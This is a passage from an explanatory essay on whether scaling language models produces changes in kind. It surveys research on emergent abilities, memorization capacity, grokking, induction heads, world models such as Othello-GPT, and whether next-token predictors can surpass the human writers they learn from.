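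These results don't fully support either side. An individual network can either have an ability or lack it, even by a continuous measure, which the scoring explanation doesn't predict. But the size at which a jump appears on a graph may depend partly on chance, so it is a poor guide to how large a network must be to have the ability.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers much thinner evidence. Hong and Hong trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time and tracked the words it produced. At one point early in training, several statistics shifted together as the model began to produce real words instead of fragments, with no matching change in the loss. The study covers only one small model, and the change came during training, not from an increase in size. Some of the measures also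 have the original problem, because a five-letter word counts as correct only if all five letters are.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. According to the review, it is still unknown which of the other jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

### Forecasting from small models

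Developers want to know what a large model will do before they pay to train it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study from Meta and New York University, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with just 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Whether they found a law depended on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which helps explain why earlier researchers found small-scale laws unreliable.

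This is encouraging for predictions of loss, though Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when anyone extends the curve a long way. Abilities are harder to predict. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and they accept that a careful choice of score reduces the irregularity without removing it. They rely instead on Du and colleagues' observation that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities. A developer can then use small runs to choose between two designs, since the one with the lower loss should also be more able, but can't tell from the loss what its abilities will be.

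Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. The loss is an average over all the training text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text, so a model's accuracy at addition can change a great deal without noticeably changing the average.

### The same formula over long tasks

So far n has been fixed and p has varied. Now fix the success rate at one half and ask how long a task the model can complete. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

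n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 steps in a row half the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 693. On a test of single steps, the better model scores only 0.9 percentage points higher, so someone looking at that test might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

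Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then tested how well real models fit it. To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they gave the models a list of words with a number attached to each, and told them at every turn which words to look up. The models had only to add the numbers to a running total. Small models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

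However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by writing false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at a later turn. This is to be expected of a next-token predictor, since a text full of bad arithmetic is likely to continue with more. Larger size alone did not fix the problem. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided it, and the best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

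The formula leaves out both this effect and the correction of mistakes, because it counts a run as failed at the first mistake. A programmer who introduces a bug and then fixes it loses some time but can still finish the project, and a model that checks its work can recover in the same way. In real tasks, then, p should be the chance of getting through a step without making an error that is never corrected.

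The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, a horizon about 90 times longer would require a failure rate per minute about 90 times lower.

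The measurements are imprecise, and they don't show that a model is reliable on tasks of that length. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time, was only 27 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant per minute, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The much lower figure suggests that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for the model, and that it fails some short ones for reasons unrelated to accumulated slips.

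In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. The growth up to that point is large enough to be credible despite these doubts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because post-training improved over the same years.

### Which kinds of change the evidence supports

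Of the five senses of a change in kind, the practical threshold has the strongest support. A model that completes 69 steps and one that completes 693 may differ only in how often they make a mistake, but an employer could give the second a job that the first would almost always fail. The faster weather calculator crossed such a threshold without any change to its program.

The evidence for abrupt jumps is mixed. Many of the famous jumps depended on how answers were scored, and GPT-3's improvement at addition looks much more gradual when scored digit by digit. The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from the two groups of networks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. There is better evidence that forecasters cannot yet reliably predict new abilities, though a missed forecast may only mean that they were watching the wrong measure.

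Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence means a whole has abilities its parts lack, and that disputes about scores and loss thresholds miss this. Like McKenzie's definition, this fits small networks as well as large ones. The finding that loss predicts scores does give a new and simpler description, but it also covers both small and large models.

That leaves the new internal procedure, on which premise A2 depends. Stored answers can't easily explain how a network trained on numbers of up to 35 digits could add 40-digit numbers, so it may have learned a procedure that the failed networks lacked. Confirming that would require looking at how the network computes the answer.

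## Stored text or a general procedure

Right answers don't show how a system arrived at them. The philosopher Ned Block made this point with an imaginary machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The machine's programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing for an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that began in the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for a person for the whole hour just by looking up replies. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. His machine differs from Searle's Chinese room, where the rulebook could contain any amount of calculation.

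If language models worked like this, premise A2 would be false. A larger model would differ from a smaller one only in having a longer list.

### Why Block's table could not exist

A rough count shows how long the list would have to be. At a loss of 1.4, it is as if the text always had about four equally likely ways to continue. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so only the judge's words multiply the entries. After n tokens from the judge, the table needs about

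4ⁿ entries

For n = 133, or about 100 words, that is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Answering a judge who types 1,200 words in the hour would require a table of more than 10⁹⁶⁰ entries.

Block knew that no one could build the machine, and his argument needed only the logical possibility, which the count doesn't affect. But the count does show that no real machine could use the table. A program that can keep up a long, unscripted conversation has to assemble its replies from smaller pieces. Those pieces could still be mostly stored text, so the next question is how much text a model can hold.

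### How much text fits into the parameters

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on strings of random tokens to measure how much the networks stored. No rule connects one random token to the next, so a network can beat chance only by storing the strings. With 2,048 possible tokens, each one carries 11 bits of information. If the network gives the right token a probability of one half instead of 1 in 2,048, only 1 bit is missing, and the researchers count the other 10 as stored.

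As a network received more strings, the amount it stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the strings. They also vary with the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that learned random answers to arithmetic questions, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter.

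At 3.6 bits each, Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters would hold about 470 gigabytes. Its 15.5 trillion training tokens, at around four characters per token, are about 62 terabytes of raw text, more than 130 times as much. But the raw size overstates how much a model would have to store, because text is partly predictable and what can be predicted doesn't need to be stored. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits for each token, which is the loss in different units. A loss of 1.4 nats is about 2 bits, so K2's own predictions could compress its training text to about 3.9 terabytes.

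| | Total | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, raw | 62 TB | 480 |
| Training text, compressed with K2's predictions | 3.9 TB | 30 |
| Every bit of K2's parameters, at 16 bits each | 2.1 TB | 16 |
| Capacity at the rate of Morris and colleagues | 0.47 TB | 3.6 |
| Capacity at the rate of Song and Ye | 0.10 TB | 0.8 |

The compressed text is about eight times too big for the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. It would not fit even if training could use every bit of every parameter. Some of the text is machine rewordings that repeat content, but nearly half of it would have to be redundant for the rest to fit even then. So K2 can't be a store of everything it was trained on. This conclusion holds whether or not 3.6 bits per parameter is the right figure for a model some 50,000 times larger than the biggest network in the random-string experiment.

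By this calculation, K2 could still store a lot of its training text. If it used all of its 470 gigabytes for compressed text, it could hold nearly 2 trillion tokens, or about 14 million books of 100,000 words each. Even at the lower rate, it could hold 3 million books. A model that stored that much could answer a great many questions by recall.

What a model stores also depends on how much text it gets. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages from the web, after removing duplicates, and tried to make the models complete each passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small collections could complete every passage. As the collection grew, the success rate fell, then levelled off close to the rate for passages the models had never been trained on. By then, the models were completing only passages that were predictable enough to guess without having seen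 them. But web pages often repeat famous speeches and software licences thousands of times, and an experiment without duplicates can't measure how well models store those.

Morris and colleagues mention one theory that a network with too much text to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. Such sharing would be the start of a general procedure. Researchers have used much simpler material than web pages to see a procedure replace stored data.

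### A network that stops looking up its sums

In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in complete tables of such sums and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 5 comes after 4.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network learned division from half of the table. It answered nearly all of its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but showed almost no ability on the other half until about step 100,000. By around a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. They called this late improvement grokking. With the table for x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised its training entries but never learned to answer the others, even when it trained on 95%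 of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs had a single layer and added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 = 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After grokking, it calculated in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a/113 of the way around, and the network represents that position by its cosine and sine.
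2. It combines the two positions with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is the position of a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. This is 1 when the two coincide and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines for several frequencies and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

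At frequency 1, for example, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network actually used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because at any one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35.

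Experiments that removed parts of the network's output suggest that it really uses this method. Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network relies on it. A better test is to interfere with the information and see whether the output changes. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

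Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier stages of training. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. From pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the circle method took shape, although performance on unseen sums didn't improve. They detected this by deleting the five frequencies and testing the network on its own training sums. The deletion did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the circle method even for answers it had already stored. From pass 9,400, it shed the stored answers and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply, whereas the marks of the child who switched to column addition might rise slowly.

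The network switched largely because of weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter a little at each training step. The circle method works with smaller parameters than the stored answers do, so weight decay favours it. Networks in this study never grokked without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

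The circle method is not the only solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. Multiplication long looked messier than addition because, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had analysed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, they could see that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A simple procedure in a larger model could likewise look messy until researchers find the right way to describe it.

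### Whether size pushes a network towards procedures

Song and Ye found that some small networks learned the general method straight away, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise all their training sums. The researchers explain that a network learns by whichever route is faster, and that memorising gets much faster as spare capacity increases. By their fitted formula, storing random data that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes, while storing data that fills a tenth of it takes about 37. Grokking, in which a network memorises first and learns the procedure later, therefore tended to begin only in networks above a certain size.

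This fits poorly with a simple reading of Argument A. With the training data held fixed, extra parameters made memorising easier and did not make the general procedure appear any sooner relative to memorising. Memorising becomes a losing strategy when there is a lot of data for each parameter, as there is for language models. K2, for example, was trained on about 30 bits of compressed text per parameter and can store only a few bits per parameter. If a large model depends on general procedures, that is probably due more to the amount of training text than to the size of the network.

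These experiments also differ from pretraining. The networks of Nanda and colleagues went through the same few thousand sums 10,000 times, whereas K2's developers avoided repeating text many times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports what it calls local grokking in a large language model. Different parts of the data go through the change at different times, and the model keeps getting better at other tasks after its training loss has levelled off. This finding would make grokking relevant to ordinary models, but it doesn't identify the procedures they learn.

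### Induction heads

Researchers have identified one procedure that ordinary language models use to continue a pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks it through the training of 34 transformers. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model receives as the tokens "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, two attention heads in different layers work together. The earlier head has already attached to every token a record of the token before it. The later one, called the induction head, searches for a token whose record is "Durs", finds "leys", and raises the probability of "leys" coming next.

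The rule works for any two tokens. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving the models strings of random tokens, each repeated once. Stored text doesn't help a model predict a random string, but an induction head can predict most of the second copy from the first.

They measured the benefit by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the extra text lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the benefit rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

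The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the induction heads had formed, the models were worse at predicting that first "Potter" because they predicted another "Dursley". This mistake suggests that the models had learned to repeat patterns rather than merely getting better at everything.

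One-layer models never acquired induction heads, because the procedure needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the network's design so that a single layer could match a token with the one before it. One-layer models then showed the same improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small models that had only attention layers, nearly all the benefit of the extra text disappeared.

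The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not run such switching-off experiments on their largest models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each during training. The induction heads and the improvement could both result from another change in the network at about the same time. Induction heads probably contribute to what large models do with a long prompt, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for most of it.

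The most important fact for Argument A is that a model needs only two layers to have induction heads. The benefit was also about the same size in small and large models. Models acquire this general procedure after training on enough text, and it separates one-layer networks from deeper ones, but not GPT-2 from GPT-4.

### How Claude knows when a line is full

A more recent paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), traced the procedure a commercial chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses to predict where a line of fixed-width text ends. Many old emails, court rulings and pieces of code have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them must also predict the line breaks. A person can see when a line has run out of room, but a model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains or how wide the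 page is.

In one of their examples, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. To get both cases right, the model has to work out the next word before it can determine whether to end the line.

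The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the line. It represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would use too much of the network's limited space. The model also estimates the line width from earlier lines and represents it on a similar curve. Some attention heads then rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when a particular number of characters remain. Several heads do this for different distances from the edge, and the model compares their combined estimate of the remaining space with the length of the next word.

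Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the model's internal activity that represented 42 characters with the average activity for another count. The model's prediction about whether to end the line changed as if the line had been shorter or longer.

The researchers also found a way to disrupt the model's counting. In records of changes to computer code, a pair of @ signs can mark a point from which to start counting. When the researchers put those two characters into the sentence about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, the counting heads attended to them and the model no longer predicted a line break. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction looked like pieces of code.

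So the procedure is general, because it works for any prose and for every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters. It is also approximate. Individual heads multiply the number of tokens by about four, the average length, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. A clean algorithm would count the characters exactly, and punctuation would not disrupt its count. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can break lines, and they cite an earlier study that found this ability among the main skills of a model with 70 million parameters.

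### The training goal and what training builds

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) uses the line-break study in a more general argument against people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. Alexander thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it.

He distinguishes several levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction and gave them brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next and adjusting when they are wrong. This learning builds knowledge and methods, such as carrying the one in a sum. A person doing a sum is not thinking about sex, although evolution rewarded reproduction, and is not aware of predicting anything. Similarly, AI companies chose a learning method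 that rewards correct token predictions, and training builds whatever machinery the model uses. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, and the model does it with machinery that counts characters and compares lengths.

This succeeds as an objection to the word "just", because the training goal does not determine the method. The modular addition network had the same goal throughout its training, but it used stored answers at pass 1,400 and trigonometry at pass 14,000.

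That network also shows the limit of the argument. If the goal doesn't determine the method, we can't infer from the goal that the method is a good one. Alexander also says that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world model, the same as a person's. The distinction between levels doesn't support that claim, because it would also be true of a model that had memorised everything. His example of a child learning addition has the same weakness. He says, while admitting that he is simplifying, that only the mechanism of addition could correctly predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but a child who had memorised that one answer would also predict it correctly.

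The goal can also affect the method. Induction heads predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" because human writing often repeats earlier phrases, and a model tends to make more errors when its own earlier answers contain errors. Astral Codex Ten allows for such differences and attributes them to what each system had to predict. But then only experiments, case by case, can show whether a model's machinery resembles ours. The comparison with evolution can't show this. The argument also doesn't depend on predictive coding, which is an influential theory of the brain but not an established fact.

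### Othello, taxis and planets

The best-known experiment on whether prediction produces a world model uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of random legal games, with no board or rules in the data. The network, called Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves almost without error. In one version, they left out every game that began with one of the four opening moves. The network still made almost no illegal moves in such games, which it could not have stored because it had never been trained on them.

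Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. They also edited that activity to change the colour of a piece on the internal board, and Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This meets Kendiukhov's demand for a causal test because it shows that the network uses the internal board, which reading the board alone could not show.

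*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, presented evidence that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might apply only when someone has just played on a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A human player would use a single rule for the entire board: pieces change colour when they are trapped in a line between two of the opponent's.

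Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can predict well even when its implicit picture of the world is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always produced a legal next turn, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist, some running in physically impossible directions. When the researchers forced a model off its route with a detour, it often failed to find another way to the destination, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have planned a new route.

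The same researchers also tested Othello networks. The one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, but the one trained on championship games did not. Random games reach many positions that experts avoid, so a network trained on them can't rely on rules that work only in familiar positions. This suggests that variety in the training data matters as well as quantity.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a second paper by Vafa and another group of colleagues, tested a transformer on planetary orbits. The researchers trained it on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to state the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force from the masses and the distance, and the law is the same in every solar system. The model had not learned this law. The formula that best described its answers was nonsense,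 and it differed from one set of solar systems to another.

The modular multiplication networks gave correct answers all along, though researchers did not at first see how. The orbit model is less likely to have contained Newton's law in a form that nobody recognised, because it gave wrong answers to a new question that could be answered with the law. It may still have held relevant knowledge that the further training failed to draw out.

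### How far this supports premise A2

According to A2, past some point a model can lower its loss only through procedures that smaller models lack. The evidence for procedures is strong. The storage calculation shows that K2 can't hold all of its training text, Othello-GPT plays correctly from openings that weren't in its training data, and induction heads continue random strings. In several of these cases, researchers changed part of the procedure and the output changed to match.

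The critics have shown that a procedure can be much narrower than it looks, but that isn't evidence for storage. A bundle of local rules is also a procedure, because it answers questions that no stored text contains. Even the line-break mechanism is partly a bundle, since it combines many rough estimates. A bundle differs from a compact law in how well it handles unfamiliar cases. The modular addition network handles them well, Claude's character counter fairly well, and the taxi models badly. A model trained on trillions of words presumably contains procedures of every quality, along with a great deal of stored text.

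A2's claim about smaller models is its weak part. Nearly all the procedures that researchers have traced in detail come from small networks or also exist in them. Induction heads form in two-layer models but never in one-layer models, modular addition needs only one layer, and a model with 70 million parameters can break lines. Minimum sizes therefore exist, but the known ones are tiny by current standards. None of these studies identifies a procedure that a model with a trillion parameters has and a model with ten billion lacks. That may only be because large networks are hard to analyze, since Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for a network with one layer.

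## Whether a predictor of human writing can surpass the writers

Even if a very large model contains procedures that smaller ones lack, many people doubt that those procedures could be better than ours, since the model got them from our writing. Their argument has three premises:

C1. Training on human text turns a language model into an imitator of the people who wrote it.

C2. An imitator can't do something better than the people it imitates.

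C3. More text and more parameters only make the imitation more accurate.

Conclusion: scale can bring a language model up to human level but not beyond it.

The 2024 New Atlantis essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* reports this kind of view among sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls the training text "fossilized" human language. They expect models to approximate what people already know ever more closely, with diminishing returns. This ceiling argument would mean that the largest models only reach the level people are already at. It wouldn't refute Argument A, because a large model could still differ in kind from a small one.

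### Why a text can be harder to predict than to write

The best-known reply is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, denies C1. The loss rewards a model for giving a high probability to what a particular writer put next, not for producing something that a person might have written, and the first can be a much harder task.

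Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that has read only as far as "8,633" has to factor it to predict "89". If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but no one knows how to factor the product in a reasonable time.

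Other kinds of text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section report what their experiment produced, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. A poet may spend an hour on a rhyme that the model must predict in one pass through its layers. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Someone who knows which errors you will make knows something about you that you don't, and could imitate you, errors included, without being equally error-prone.

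In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the newsletter AGI Friday gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. They note that a man farms bats and has a cough, and later that he has a fever. Predicting the fever takes insight that recording it does not. Suppose half of the coughing patients farm bats, and 90% of those develop a fever, compared with 10% of the rest. A model that has learned only that half of all coughing patients develop a fever has a loss of 0.69 when it predicts whether the record will report one. A model that has learned the connection with bats has an average loss of 0.33, even if no doctor ever noticed the connection.

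Ilya Sutskever, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same point with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and says, "The murderer is..." To predict the next word, the model has to work out who did it. If there are six suspects and the model gives each the same probability, its loss is 1.79 nats. If it uses the clues to give the right name a 95% probability, its loss is 0.05 nats. In an interview that The New Atlantis quotes, Sutskever said more generally that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality."

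An early experiment at OpenAI fits this claim. In 2017, Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews and found that it had also become excellent at detecting whether a review was positive or negative. A reviewer's mood affects their choice of words, so a network that tracks the mood predicts the words better.

Predicting the reviews or the novel doesn't take a model past human ability. Anyone can tell an angry review from a happy one. The novelist knew who the murderer was, and sharp readers can work it out. The disease records are a better test, because the doctors who wrote them didn't understand what they were describing.

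### What a lower loss doesn't guarantee

Yudkowsky shows that better predictions keep lowering the loss past human level, but not that training will produce them. He says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. Given a list of products followed by their two prime factors, a model that can't factor can still lower its loss by learning that the second number in each line is odd and has about half as many digits as the first.

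He also claims that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Commenters on his essay objected that being human has no maximum score either, since a person can always get better at predicting things and achieving goals. Calculating the digits of π is also harder than being human in this sense, because no one can do it perfectly. The claim is true of nearly every open-ended task, so it is little help in predicting what a language model will become.

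The medical example has a similar gap. According to AGI Friday, a network that keeps getting more accurate ends up with a theory of the disease, from which it can predict what medicine will help. But the drop from 0.69 to 0.33 requires only a correlation between bats and fever, and correlations can mislead about whether a medicine helps. If doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients, the records will contain more deaths among people who took it. A model that predicts those records well may give "died" a higher probability after the drug's name, even if the drug saves lives.

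A model could also use shortcuts to name the culprit in the detective novel. The training text may include reviews that give away the ending, or so many novels of this type that the model learns to pick the least likely character. Solving the case also barely lowers the loss. A 100,000-word novel has about 133,000 tokens, so saving 1.74 on one of them lowers the average loss by 0.000013. The estimated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was over 2,000 times larger. Training would teach a model to solve the case by reasoning only if following motives and alibis also helped to predict many other words in many other books. That is plausible, but it depends on the training text as well as on the goal of prediction.

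Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, argues that models usually take shortcuts. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets fairly well by adding small circles, or epicycles, to the large circles on which they thought the planets moved. Adding more epicycles brought no one closer to Newton's inverse square law. Many rules can fit the same pattern, and a model that fits the pattern may have found any of them. Krishnan cites Gold's theorem that, if the range of possible rules is wide enough, no method is guaranteed ever to settle on the right one from correct examples alone.

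Krishnan tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in only eight ways, so a list of eight entries gives the complete rule. He reports that small transformers did not reliably find such rules, but he gives few details. The planetary-orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which he also cites, is stronger evidence.

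Under Gold's theorem, a learner that sees only correct examples isn't guaranteed to find the rules behind them, though it may still do so. Children learn grammar mostly from correct sentences, and the modular addition networks found an exact method from correct sums. Krishnan accepts that, with enough data, models discover the underlying principles of some things, but he thinks the process isn't robust. He thinks having the model write out its reasoning only partly helps, because it learned its patterns of reasoning in the same way.

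### Answers that sound likely

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained on next-word prediction would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same method decodes any sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13% when it was unlikely. At reversing a list of words, it scored 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

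GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 13 places appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place cipher. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

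A person who can use one of these ciphers can use the other, so GPT-4 fell short of the people who write such messages. Later models narrowed the gap. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time and from the first letters 100% of the time. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones.

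*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar tendency in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 decoded a test message correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". When encoding a message, it reasoned correctly step by step but gave the wrong final answer.

These models are all old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding a component that runs Python code, since a program decodes likely and unlikely sentences equally well. Many chatbots can now run code. The results also don't establish a limit on what predictors can do, since a system that fails at a rare cipher can still beat people at something else.

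### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained only to predict can outdo everyone in its training data. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model received only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The records contained the moves and the result but no ratings, and no one gave the models the rules of chess.

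The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap.

The two models surpassed their players only when the researchers sampled moves at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting, written τ, that controls how a program picks from a model's probabilities. Each probability p becomes

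p^(1/τ), rescaled so that the total is 1

At τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. At τ = 0.001, the setting that worked best, the program almost always picks the most probable move.

To see why this helps, suppose every player in some position finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at τ = 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near τ = 0, it finds the best move every time, because it plays whichever move is most common among the players.

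Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if every expert contributes equally to every position, a perfect imitator at τ = 1 scores the average of its experts and so never beats the best of them. C2 is therefore true of exact imitation under these conditions. But one change to how the imitator picks moves can improve its play without further training.

The low temperature raised the chance of winning from a position by only about two percentage points on average compared with sampling at τ = 1, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. This makes sense in chess, where a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

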